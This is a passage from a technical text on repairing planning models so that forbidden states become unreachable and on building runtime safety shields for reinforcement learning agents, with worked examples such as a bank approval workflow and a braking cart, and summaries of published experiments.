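A modeller can combine these methods. AGA finds a repair in seconds on most tasks, and if *M* allows its edits, the smallest repair can be no larger. The modeller can then limit depth-first search to repairs with fewer edits. On the synthetic tasks with 16 plans, AGA's repair has 16 edits, so the limit would be 15, at which depth-first search succeeded. With 32 plans, the limit would be 31, which is high enough for the 21-edit optimum, but the search might still run out of time.

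Any repair that may be too large is also worth trimming. AGA, for example, can make unnecessary edits because it removes the chosen fact from every action that adds it, including actions that nobody could ever take. To trim a repair, the modeller undoes one edit at a time and calls the planner. If the task is still unsolvable, the edit was unnecessary and can stay undone. Trimming needs one planner call per edit and leaves only necessary edits, though a completely different set of edits may still be smaller.

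None of these methods considers what the names of actions and facts mean, so they don't favor a sensible repair over a degenerate one of the same size. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, tested whether language models can use the names. They asked 15 models to propose repairs for 12 planning domains with deliberately inserted errors. In one version of the test the models saw only the faulty domain, and in the other they also saw plans that should work and plans that should fail. They compared the results with those of Lin and colleagues' repair algorithm, which doesn't use names.

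Of the models, GLM 5.2 matched the known corrections most closely. It scored 0.87 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the algorithm scored 0.49. But GLM 5.2's repairs passed only 82% of the tests on average, while the algorithm's repairs pass all of them by construction. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest pass rate of any model, 92%, but it passed just 6% of the tests in one domain. The models are improving quickly. Without extra reasoning effort, the best match with the known corrections was 0.53 among models released in 2025 and 0.85 among those released in 2026. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher warn that the domains are public, so the models may have seen some of the corrections in training.

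They suggest using a language model to rank the possible edits and a symbolic method to guarantee the result. This would suit a repair search well, because depth-first search has to try the edits in some order and Monte Carlo tree search with α = 0.2 may never get past the first few. A language model could put "`approve` also requires `under-review`" ahead of "`escalate` no longer adds `escalated`". A bad ranking might make the search slower or the repair worse, but the planner would still have to prove that no route to the forbidden state was left.

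## Checking what a repair still allows

A proof that a repaired task has no plan covers one forbidden property and one starting state, and it gives no information about what the agent can still do. A modeller can fill these gaps with four checks, in this order:

1. Run a planner on the repaired task again, once for each forbidden property, including those the repair wasn't meant to address.
2. Repeat this from every other starting state that the real system can have.
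3. Use the planner to test whether each wanted outcome is still reachable.
4. Ask someone who knows the work whether each edit makes sense.

The expert comes last so that a busy compliance officer reviews only edits that have passed the other checks, which a program can run as often as necessary. Rechecking every forbidden property matters most in models where an action can require a fact to be false, because an edit that closes one route to a forbidden state can open another, as in the earlier example of the payment on hold.

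### The smallest repair can lose an outcome

The workflow used so far is easy to repair because making `approve` require `under-review` keeps both outcomes. The original example by Pozanco and colleagues is harder to repair well. It has `application-complete` and `safe-client` instead of `under-review` and `decision-pending`. The table below assumes that no action deletes anything and that staff can escalate only a completed application.

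| Action | Preconditions | Add effects |
|---|---|---|
| submit | `documents-submitted` | `application-complete` |
| escalate | `application-complete`, `client-concerns` | `escalated` |
| approve | `application-complete` | `approved` |

The case again starts with its documents submitted and client concerns on record. Staff can now reach the forbidden state by approving and escalating the case in either order, since approving a case no longer stops them from escalating it.

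This version has 32 weakening edits, and 12 of them are complete repairs on their own. Every one of the 12 makes approval or escalation unreachable, or both. Here are three of them, along with a repair that takes two edits:

| Repair | Edits | Is `approved` reachable? | Is `escalated` reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `escalate` no longer adds `escalated` | 1 | Yes | No |
| `approve` no longer adds `approved` | 1 | No | Yes |
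| `approve` also requires `safe-client` | 1 | No | Yes |
| `approve` also deletes `escalated`, and `escalate` also deletes `approved` | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The `safe-client` repair is one of the fixes Pozanco and colleagues suggest. It rules out approval here because no action adds `safe-client`, so a client who starts without it never gets it.

With the two-edit repair, either outcome is still reachable, but the two can never be true at once. Neither fact is true at the start, `submit` affects neither, and `approve` and `escalate` each add one fact and delete the other. Both edits are necessary. If only `approve` deleted the other action's fact, staff could make both facts true by approving a case and then escalating it. If only `escalate` did, they could do the same in the reverse order.

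A method that minimises edits will never return this repair, because one-edit repairs exist. Bercher and colleagues call choosing among repaired models an important but little-studied research question.

### Would the two edits make sense at a bank?

After the two-edit repair, staff can still submit a case, escalate it and approve it. They can follow the whole route that used to lead to failure, and only the final facts differ. Replaying that route is a quick way to spot such repairs. If every action still applies, the repair depends entirely on changed effects, and the expert has to judge whether those effects would really happen.

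If `escalate` deletes `approved`, sending a case for a closer look suspends its approval. A bank can do that before it opens the account, but probably not after the client has moved money out of it. If `approve` deletes `escalated`, approving a case closes the escalation. This is reasonable if `escalated` means "waiting for a specialist" and the specialist gives the approval. If any clerk can approve the case, the edit lets the clerk overrule the specialist and take the case out of the specialist's queue, which the rule was presumably meant to prevent.

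A repair with three edits is closer to how an office handles paperwork. `submit` deletes `documents-submitted`, and both `approve` and `escalate` delete `application-complete`. Each action then deletes the condition it depends on, so a completed application can be approved or escalated, but not both. But this means nobody can ever approve an escalated case, even if the specialist finds nothing wrong. The workflow has no action for the specialist's decision, and a repair can't add one because edits only change existing actions. The most useful feedback from an expert reviewing a repair may be that the model is missing a step.

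### Different clients, different results

The `safe-client` repair looks bad partly because the test case is a client with concerns on record. The results change for other clients:

| Repair | Client with concerns | Client declared safe | Client with both on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| `escalate` no longer adds `escalated` | Approval only | Approval only | Approval only |
| `approve` no longer adds `approved` | Escalation only | Neither | Escalation only |
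| `approve` also requires `safe-client` | Escalation only | Approval only | Forbidden state reachable |
| The two-edit repair | Either, never together | Approval only | Either, never together |

A bank may not want staff to approve any client with unresolved concerns. Requiring `safe-client` then works well as a repair, since it sends safe clients to approval and the others to escalation. But it fails for a client whom the bank declared safe last year and who has since raised concerns. The bank would have to make sure that no case can start with both facts, or choose a different repair.

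The two-edit repair is safe for all three clients. The safety argument requires only that the case not be both approved and escalated at the start, so it covers every starting state that isn't already forbidden.

Somebody still has to work out which starting states are possible. Bercher and colleagues point to a framework by Grundke and others (2024) that uses logical rules to describe which planning problems are legal in a domain. It was purely theoretical when they wrote, but its inventors hope it will lead to programs that generate valid problems automatically. A modeller could use those problems to test a repair.

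### Counting the outcomes that survive

Klassen and McIlraith's *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)* gives a definition that helps measure the damage a repair does. When an agent shares its surroundings with others, its plan has a negative side effect if another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't afterwards. Given a list of goals for the other agents, a *goal-set-preserving* plan keeps as many of them achievable as possible.

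In one example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver might want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon might want to reach a fountain. The truck would have to clean four squares to keep all three goals achievable. If it can clean only three, it can keep at most two of the goals achievable.

The same count works for repairs. The modeller pairs each starting state with each outcome reachable from it before the repair, leaves out any pair that nobody wants, and counts how many of the rest are still reachable afterward. The three clients above give five pairs, approval for all three and escalation for the two with concerns. If the bank wants all five, the two-edit repair keeps five, removing `escalated` from `escalate` keeps three, and removing `approved` from `approve` keeps two. If the third client is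 possible, the `safe-client` repair is ruled out because it fails the safety check.

Such a count can miss a serious loss, because `approved` is still reachable even if approving a case now takes twelve steps instead of two. Klassen and McIlraith also define side effects on *plans*, which occur when another agent's intended plan no longer works, even if another route to the goal exists. Testing the staff's usual procedures as well as their goals would reveal the ten extra steps.

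### Building the demands into the search

These tests can reject a bad repair but can't find a better one. For that, the modeller has to include the wanted behaviour in the search. ALLMIN has no constraints of this kind, but its linear program can easily accommodate them. For each plan that must keep working, the program tracks the facts after every step, as it does for a route to failure, and three more constraints make the plan succeed. If *a* is the plan's next action after *i* steps:

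- *s*ᵢ(*f*) = 1 for every fact *f* that *a* already requires.
- *s*ᵢ(*f*) ≥ `newpre(a, f)` for every other fact, so an edit can add only preconditions that are true at that point.
- *s*ₙ(*f*) = 1 after the last step *n*, for every fact in the wanted outcome.

The loop that adds routes to failure as the planner finds them doesn't need to change. It now returns the smallest repair that keeps the wanted plans. If the modeller supplies "submit, approve" and "submit, escalate", the program rules out all 12 one-edit repairs, so the repair needs at least two edits. If the program has no solution, no allowed repair keeps all the wanted plans, and the modeller has to give up one of them or allow more edits.

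### Repair from plans that must work and plans that must fail

Lin and colleagues' method uses both positive plans, which must work, and negative plans, each of which must fail at a marked step. Because the flawed model may reject positive plans, the method also needs edits that make actions easier to carry out, such as removing a precondition.

The search is based on *conflicts*. A simple conflict is a set of edits from which every correct repair must include at least one. A complex conflict applies only to repairs that make certain edits, and requires them to make at least one of some others too. Like the implicit hitting set methods described earlier, the program works in a loop. It finds the smallest set of edits that satisfies every conflict so far, replays the plans, and adds a new conflict for each plan that gives the wrong result.

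Suppose a negative plan still gets past its marked step. To block it, a repair must ensure that the action at that step requires a fact that is false at that point. If the action already requires a fact that is true, the conflict includes removing the fact from the last action that added it, or making a later action delete it. If a fact is false and the action doesn't require it, the conflict includes adding it as a precondition. If a fact is true and not yet required, blocking the plan takes two edits, making the fact a precondition and making it false. The conflict lists only the first, because any repair that uses this fact has to include that edit.

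Lin and colleagues illustrate the method with four actions. Nothing is true at the start.

| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | none | *p*, *z* | none |
| *a*₂ | *z* | *q* | *z* |
| *a*₃ | *q* | none | none |
| *a*₄ | *p*, *z* | none | none |

The plan *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ must fail at *a*₃, and the plan *a*₁, *a*₄ must fail at *a*₄. The example leaves out preconditions that require a fact to be false.

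In round 1, with no edits, both plans work. To stop *a*₃, a repair has to remove *q* from the add effects of *a*₂ or make *a*₃ require *z* or *p*. To stop *a*₄, it has to remove *p* or *z* from the add effects of *a*₁ or make *a*₄ require *q*.

In round 2, the program takes one edit from each conflict. Suppose it makes *a*₃ require *p* and stops *a*₁ from adding *z*. Then *a*₄ fails, as it should, but *a*₂ also fails because it needs *z*, so the longer plan stops one step too early. The program adds a complex conflict: if *a*₁ no longer adds *z*, then *a*₂ must no longer require it.

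In round 3, removing *z* from *a*₁ would now take a third edit, so the program looks for a pair of edits that leaves it out. It might remove *p* from *a*₁ and make *a*₃ require *p*, and both plans would then fail at the right step.

Lin and colleagues write that any smallest set of edits would work in the third round, but only five of the six such sets would. The exception makes *a*₃ require *p* and *a*₄ require *q*. The longer plan would still succeed with those edits, because *p* is true when the plan reaches *a*₃. The program would detect this when it replayed the plan, and would then run another round.

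Marking steps also protects legitimate behaviour. If the plans were allowed to fail at any step, removing *z* from *a*₁ would stop both with a single edit, but it would also make *a*₂ impossible after *a*₁. By marking *a*₃, the modeller declares that the steps before it are legitimate and must remain possible.

### How many errors the method fixes

To test the method, Lin and colleagues inserted random errors into 15 standard domains. They made 20% of the action schemas in each domain too lax, for instance by deleting a precondition. They then picked 20% again and made those too strict, for instance by adding one. A planner supplied positive plans that worked only in the correct domain and negative plans that worked only in the flawed one.

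For comparison, they ran a 2023 method from Lin, Grastien and Bercher's *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, which uses only positive plans. They also built three flawed domains by hand, with errors like those in a robot's planning model that leaves out physical limits. In the table, precision is the share of a repair's edits that fix an inserted error, and recall is the share of inserted errors that the repair fixes. All figures are averages over five runs.

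| Test | Precision with negative plans | Precision without | Recall with negative plans | Recall without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 domains with random errors | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Blocksworld, errors in `clear` | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Blocksworld, errors in `handempty` | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Gripper, errors in `free` | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Negative plans raised recall in 14 of the 15 domains and left it unchanged in the other. Lin and colleagues write that precision improved in more than half of the domains, but in their results it rose in five, stayed the same in three and fell in seven. They attribute the falls to chance, since the solver picks at random among equally small repairs.

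The handcrafted domains show most clearly why negative plans matter. In one, Lin and colleagues removed the rule that a block must be clear before the robot arm can move it. The flawed model accepted plans it should have rejected, but it still accepted every correct plan, so the older method found nothing to repair. A model that needs shielding has much the same problem, because it also allows too much.

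A recall of 0.44 is still low, since on average more than half of the errors survived in models that gave the right result on every listed plan. Longer lists didn't reliably raise recall. In the card game Freecell, 62 positive and 120 negative plans led to a recall of 0.55, while two positive and six negative plans were enough to fix every error in the puzzle game Sokoban.

The approval workflow shows how errors can remain after a repair. Suppose the bank lists four plans. "Submit, approve" and "submit, escalate" must work, "submit, escalate, approve" must fail at the approval, and "submit, approve, escalate" must fail at the escalation. There are six smallest repairs, each with two edits. One makes `approve` require that `escalated` is false and `escalate` require that `approved` is false. This is probably the best repair so far for the bank, since it keeps both outcomes and doesn't erase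 any records. Pozanco and colleagues' definition doesn't allow it, because their preconditions can only require facts to be true.

Another of the six repairs makes `approve` and `escalate` both delete `application-complete`. It also gives the right result on all four plans, but staff can still escalate a case, submit its documents again and then approve it. Four of the six repairs can be bypassed in this way. The method can't distinguish them from the other two because no plan on the list submits a case twice. A modeller who uses the method for shielding should therefore run a planner on the repaired model and add any plan that still reaches a forbidden state to the negative plans.

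### Demands on infinitely many plans

No finite list can cover every sequence in which someone approves a case after escalating it, since there may be any number of steps in between. Sheng and Bercher replace the list with patterns in temporal logic. Each constraint has its own starting state, its own goal, a pattern of actions and one of four types:

| Type | What it demands | An example for the bank |
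|---|---|---|
| Positive | Every sequence that fits the pattern is a plan | Submitting and then approving a case gets it approved |
| Negative | No sequence that fits the pattern is a plan | Nobody can approve a case after escalating it |
| Existential | At least one plan fits the pattern | There is some way to get a case escalated |
| Universal | Every plan fits the pattern | Every route to approval includes a submission |

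For the negative example, the modeller leaves the goal empty. Every sequence that staff can carry out then counts as a plan, so the constraint bans the sequences whatever state they end in.

The first three checks at the start of this section can all become constraints on the repair. For each starting state, a universal constraint with an impossible pattern makes the forbidden state unreachable, and an existential constraint for each wanted outcome keeps that outcome reachable. Sheng and Bercher prove that a mixture of all four constraint types is no harder, by complexity class, than ordinary planning. Their result is theoretical, so a modeller would still need a program that finds such repairs.

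Patterns are also easy to get wrong. Sheng and Bercher write their rule about the robot and its blocks as a universal constraint with an empty goal and this pattern:

G(pick → X(¬pick U drop))

G means "always", X means "at the next step", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". In words, after every pick there must be no further pick until a drop. But "until" also demands that the drop eventually happens. With an empty goal, picking up a block and stopping there counts as a plan, and it breaks the rule because no drop follows. Any longer sequence with a pick in it could stop at the same point. The only way to satisfy the constraint is therefore to make picking impossible. A version that bans only the double pick is:

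G ¬(pick ∧ X(¬drop U pick))

where ∧ means "and". This says that a pick is never followed by another pick without a drop in between. Adding an existential constraint that some plan includes a pick would have exposed the mistake, since no repair could satisfy both it and the original rule.

### Keeping behaviour when the edits apply to whole schemas

When a repair edits whole schemas, as Lin and colleagues' method does, requiring it to keep one wanted plan possible can protect many actions. If the schema for approving a case must still work for one client, no edit can disable it for everyone. But the modeller may not want to specify which client, officer or branch the plan involves.

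*A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans* (Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot, 2026) lets the modeller leave such details as placeholders. The repair must then make the plan work for at least one way of filling them in. An earlier method, by Bavandpour and others (2025), filled in the placeholders one action at a time and kept track of the edits needed so far. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot instead treat the whole plan as a timetable. Each effect becomes an entry that sets a fact's value at a certain step, and each precondition an entry that requires a fact to have a certain value. A solver has to match every precondition with an earlier effect that nothing has since undone. If it can't, it looks for the fewest edits that would make this possible, where an edit removes a precondition or an effect, or adds an effect. In their tests, this approach was competitive with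 the 2023 method on fully specified plans and much better than Bavandpour and others' method on plans with placeholders.

The method can't produce a shield by itself. It accepts only plans that must work, and it never adds a precondition, because a new precondition can't help a plan succeed. It would be more useful after shielding, when a modeller finds that a wanted outcome has become unreachable and needs to know which edits would restore it. Any of those edits might reopen a route to the forbidden state, so the modeller would have to repeat the checks.

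Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot also describe a problem that arises when two placeholders in a schema stand for the same object. A move action deletes the old location and adds the new one. If both are the same place, the action deletes and adds the same fact, which ends up true under the usual planning rules. A new delete effect in a schema may likewise work for almost every combination of objects but do nothing when two of them are the same, so the planner has to recheck the grounded task with those combinations included.

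## Building a runtime shield for a learning agent

To build a runtime shield, designers need to know which actions are safe in each state. They determine this by computing the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can always avoid forbidden states.

The computation treats the environment as an opponent in a game. On each turn the agent picks an action, and the environment picks any of the results that the model says are possible. The agent loses if the game ever reaches a forbidden state. Real environments are seldom hostile, but a strategy that works against the worst possible replies also works against random ones. The algorithm has four steps:

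1. Start with the set of all states that are not forbidden.
2. Remove every state in which no action is sure to stay inside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing. The remaining set is the winning region.
4. In each state of the winning region, allow exactly the actions that are sure to stay inside it.

In symbols, let next(*s*, *a*) be the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and let *W*₀ be the set of states that are not forbidden. Each round computes

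*W*ᵢ₊₁ = {*s* ∈ *W*ᵢ : next(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *W*ᵢ for some action *a*}

If the environment is an MDP, next(*s*, *a*) contains every state that *a* can lead to from *s* with nonzero probability, however small. The algorithm doesn't otherwise use the probabilities. Every round except the last removes at least one state, so the algorithm always finishes on a finite model.

### A cart that has to stop in time

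Suppose a cart runs along a track of cells numbered from 0, and the cells from 10 on are forbidden. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3. On each turn the agent can brake to lower the speed by one, hold to keep it the same, or accelerate to raise it by one, within those limits. The cart then moves forward by its new speed. Ten cells and four speeds give 40 states that are not forbidden.

| Round | States the algorithm removes | Reason |
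|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed 3 at cells 8 and 9, speed 2 at cell 9 | Even braking takes the cart to cell 10 or beyond |
| 2 | Speed 3 at cell 7 | Braking takes the cart to cell 9 at speed 2, which round 1 removed, and anything else crashes at once |
| 3 | None | Every remaining state has a safe action |

The winning region has 36 states. At cell 6 and speed 3, the shield allows only braking. If the cart held its speed, it would reach cell 9, short of the edge, but no action could then prevent a crash on the next turn. A filter that checked only one move ahead would have let the agent hold.

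The whole shield for this cart fits in a small table of speed limits:

| Cell the cart is in | Highest new speed the shield allows |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | 2 |
| 7 or 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

Nobody had to write these limits. The modeller supplied only a rule about position and a description of how the cart moves.

So far, each action has had only one possible outcome. Now suppose the track is icy, and a moving cart may slide an extra cell. An action is safe only if the cart stays inside the set both with and without the slide. The algorithm now removes seven states instead of four, and the agent may move at speed 3 only from cell 0, at speed 2 only from cells 0 to 4, and at speed 1 only from cells 0 to 7. These limits are the same whether the cart slides on half of its moves or on one in a million.

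### Why no safe shield allows more

The shield is safe because every state in the winning region has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action keeps the agent in the region. An agent that starts inside can therefore keep acting forever without leaving.

It is also the most permissive safe shield, meaning that it allows every action that any other safe shield allows. From a state that the algorithm removed in round 1, the environment can respond to any action by moving to a forbidden state. From a state removed in a later round, it can respond by moving to a forbidden state or to one removed in an earlier round. By repeating such moves, the environment can force a failure from any removed state. If another shield allows an action that this one blocks, the environment can respond to that action by leaving the winning region and then force a failure, so the other shield isn't safe.

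A model and a set of forbidden states determine exactly one most permissive shield, whereas the modeller often had to choose between several repairs of the same size.

"Most permissive" is relative to the model, though. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every action their shield blocks, some environment that fits the model would make the action dangerous, whatever the agent did afterwards. The real environment may also fit the model but be safer than that one. If the track never freezes, the shield for the icy track slows the cart unnecessarily.

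The result also requires a rule that forbids bad states outright. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the rule allows a small probability of reaching a bad state, no shield can always be both safe and maximally permissive.

A permissive shield also does not make the agent do anything useful, because a cart that never leaves cell 0 satisfies every limit in the table.

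### From supervisory control to shields

Control engineers used the same construction in the 1980s. Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), studied systems that generate sequences of events, such as a factory in which machines start jobs, finish them and break down. An outside supervisor can prevent *controllable* events, such as starting a job, but not *uncontrollable* ones, such as a breakdown. The supervisor watches past events and disables some of the controllable ones that could come next, so that the sequence always stays within a set of legal sequences.

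A supervisor could often satisfy the rules by disabling everything it can, so the goal is to find one that satisfies them while disabling as little as possible. Ramadge and Wonham reduced the problem to finding the largest *controllable* set of legal sequences, where controllable means that no uncontrollable event can lead out of the set. In a companion paper, *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, Wonham and Ramadge computed this set by starting with all the legal sequences and repeating the same shrinking step until nothing changed. The shield algorithm does this with states instead of sequences. The agent's actions correspond to controllable events, and the environment's replies correspond to uncontrollable ones.

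Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, a short history of the field, recall that computer scientists at first found the idea trivial and control engineers found it impractical. One anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and only the third journal to consider the main paper accepted it. The practical objection was partly justified, because ten machines with five states each have almost ten million combined states, and early programs that listed every state soon ran out of memory.

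In their 2015 work on hardware, Bloem and colleagues also solved a game to build the shield, but they didn't model the circuit it protects. The shield has to work with any circuit, so they used only the rules.

One of Bloem and colleagues' traffic-light rules requires both roads to have a red light before the green light passes from one to the other, so the shield must keep track of which road last had a green light. Mistakes by the controller also create a problem that doesn't arise with the cart. If the controller turns both lights green, the intended signal may have been either of two legal ones, and the right correction on later steps depends on which. The shield tracks both possibilities and drops one when the controller's later signals rule it out. Bloem and colleagues let the shield deviate from the controller for at most *k* steps in a row after a mistake. If the controller makes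 a second mistake during that time, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer tries to minimize its corrections.

Alshiekh and colleagues combined rules that have memory with a model of the environment in one game. Each state of the game records the situation in the model and the agent's progress through each rule. In their running example, an agent controls the valve that fills a 100-litre water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its new setting for three seconds. An open valve lets in one or two litres per second, and up to one litre per second flows out.

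The game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at two litres per second could add six litres while nothing flows out. It also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because the tank could lose three litres before the valve can open again. The agent's task is to save energy, but the shield's designers don't need to know how energy use depends on the water level.

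### Masking, replacement and projection

Once designers know which actions are safe, they must choose how the shield will restrict the agent to them. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues reviewed 47 papers in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and found three methods. *Masking* is preemptive shielding, in which the agent chooses from a list of safe actions. *Replacement* and *projection* are post-posed shielding, which corrects unsafe choices. Replacement substitutes some safe action, either a random one or a fixed fallback such as braking. Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent chose.

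The cart shows how much the choice can matter. At cell 5 and speed 2, braking and holding are safe and accelerating is not. Suppose the agent's policy is random and, left alone, would accelerate 60% of the time:

| Method | Brake | Hold | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Masking | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Replacement with a random safe action | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Replacement with braking | 70% | 30% | 0% |
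| Projection | 10% | 90% | 0% |

Masking scales up the probabilities of the safe actions to total 100%, keeping their original proportions. Projection replaces every attempt to accelerate with holding, the nearest safe action. This changes the current move the least, but it can leave the agent fewer safe actions on the next one. After holding, the cart is at cell 7 with speed 2 and can only brake. If it had braked instead, it would be at cell 6 with speed 1, where all three actions are safe. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, repeated projection onto the edge of the safe set also soon left very few safe actions.

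The methods also have different requirements. Masking requires the shield to check every action before each move, and the learning algorithm must be able to accept the resulting list. Replacement needs only one known safe action. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which is natural for a steering angle but may not exist for a list of unrelated commands. It also has to solve an optimisation problem whenever the agent proposes an unsafe action. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors sometimes left that problem without a solution, so they still needed a fallback action.

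A shield that replaces unsafe actions can follow the agent's preferences more closely if the agent ranks several actions. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield takes the first safe action in the ranking and chooses one itself only if all the ranked actions are unsafe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) suggest a similar rule, which picks the safe action that the agent currently values most.

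Their paper presents TempestPy, a library that connects a program that computes shields to Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning. Previously, users had to load the shield's table of safe actions into their own software by hand. They still have to supply a model of the environment and a function that maps the agent's observations to states of that model. For the cart, this function would only need to read the cell and the speed.

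### What the learner records about an overridden action

A learning agent improves its policy from records of what it did and what followed. An override makes these records ambiguous, because the agent chose one action and the environment responded to another. Suppose the agent at cell 5 and speed 2 tries to accelerate, the shield makes it hold, and the cart earns reward *r*. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this:

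| Name | What the learner records |
|---|---|
| Naive | It accelerated and earned *r* |
| Adaption penalty | It accelerated and earned *r* minus a penalty |
| Safe action | It held and earned *r* |
| Both | It held and earned *r*, and it accelerated and earned *r* minus a penalty |

From the naive record, the agent learns that accelerating here is as good as holding. This is true while the shield is on, since both lead to the same move, but the agent has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action. A penalty gives it a reason but, like any other change to the reward, can distort learning if engineers choose its size badly.

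Recording the safe action accurately describes what happened, but it suits only some learning algorithms. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from any action, including one the shield chose. *On-policy* algorithms assume that the recorded actions came from the agent's current policy, and the shield's actions break that assumption.

Masking avoids the ambiguity because the agent only ever chooses actions that it then carries out. But the learning rule has to respect the mask too. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the long-run return from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each move to a new state *s′*, it corrects the estimate in proportion to

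*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in *s′*. With a mask, the maximum should cover only the safe ones. Otherwise an overoptimistic guess about an action that the agent can never try, and so can never correct, would raise the estimates for states that lead to it.

Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield need not stop a learning algorithm from converging. The shield and the environment together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on every MDP converges on this one. This argument requires that the shield choose replacement actions in the same way throughout training and that the learner be able to observe the shield's internal state. If the agent couldn't tell how long the valve had been open, the same action in the same apparent state would sometimes work and sometimes fail.

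### Early evidence on learning with a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four kinds of task. Each shield they timed took two seconds or less to compute.

| Task | What the shield enforced | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot visiting regions of a grid in order | No crashes, and in one version no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | Tended to learn faster |
| Car driving round a block | No hitting the walls | Learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
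| Submarine in the Atari game *Seaquest* | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not without any divers while there is plenty left | About the same score, with no violations |
| Water tank | No overflow, no running dry, three seconds between valve changes | Reached the best policy much sooner |

The grid tests also compared ways of handling overrides. In the larger grid, which had a moving opponent, the robot found the best path only when it ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty for unsafe ones. With penalties, or with only one action in the ranking, it settled on a worse route. In the smaller grid, the robot could reach the highest reward with a shield or with ordinary penalties, but not with large penalties and no shield.

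Krasowski and colleagues ran a broader comparison on two standard control problems: keeping a pendulum upright and holding a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) steady against random disturbances. They gave all three methods the same set of safe states and trained each with five learning algorithms, ten times per algorithm. No shielded agent broke the safety rule, but the unshielded agents did, even after their learning had levelled off.

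On the quadrotor, the harder problem, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than masking or projection and intervened less often. Masking had mostly been used with short lists of actions. To apply it to continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues had to approximate the safe set by a box centred in the full range of actions, which put masking at a disadvantage because the box can exclude many safe actions.

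The results also depended on what was recorded for learning when the shield overrode an action. Penalizing overridden actions worked best with both replacement and projection, and raised their average reward above that of the unshielded agents. Recording the safe action, alone or with a penalty, helped projection but hurt replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that the replacement action is often far from anything the agent would have chosen, which is a particular problem for on-policy algorithms.

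This seems to conflict with the larger grid, where penalties made the result worse, but the tasks and algorithms were very different. Krasowski and colleagues expect that penalties may need careful tuning on other tasks, or may fail. Results from two small stabilisation problems don't show which method is best in general. For a short list of actions, Krasowski and colleagues still recommend masking because it is easy to build and works well in practice.

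Shields can speed up learning partly because the agent's attempts last longer. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, measured this in a maze with hidden traps. An agent moving at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average, while one with a shield couldn't crash and reached the exit after about 47. Sometimes reaching the exit by luck gives the agent a reward to learn from. In another task, where the agent had to evade a faster robot, random moves reached the goal about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one, and the shield made little difference to learning.

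Reward during training can also overstate how much a shield helps an agent learn. An agent whose shield prevents crashes will outscore an unshielded one before either has learned anything. To separate this protection from any effect on learning, researchers have to train agents with and without a shield and then test them all under the same conditions.

### When a trained agent loses its shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test on a two-player version of the game Snake. Each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before its opponent does, or to cut the opponent off, and it loses if it runs into the other snake or itself. The shield estimates the risk of a collision over the next few moves and blocks any action whose risk is too high.

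They trained four agents for 270,000 steps each, one without a shield and three with one. Two of the three learned with what Könighofer and colleagues call an *informed* shield, which gave the agent a penalty of 100 for every action it blocked. The strict informed shield blocked actions with a collision risk above 1%, and the lenient one blocked those above 50%. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one:

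| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict informed shield | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient informed shield | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well, and the small differences between them could easily be due to chance. Training behind a shield therefore gave little lasting advantage, even though the three shielded agents had earned more reward during training. With the shield off, the agent trained without one was clearly the best, because it had crashed often enough to learn what to avoid. The others had not, so they could mistake a dangerous move for a good one.

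Penalizing blocked actions helped but didn't close the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because a shield blocks moves that could lead to a collision several steps later. The agent is penalized for turning into a corridor without seeing the crash at the other end, so it is harder to learn which moves bring a penalty. They conclude that an agent trained with a shield should keep it afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues had already given the same advice, whether or not the agent was penalized during training.

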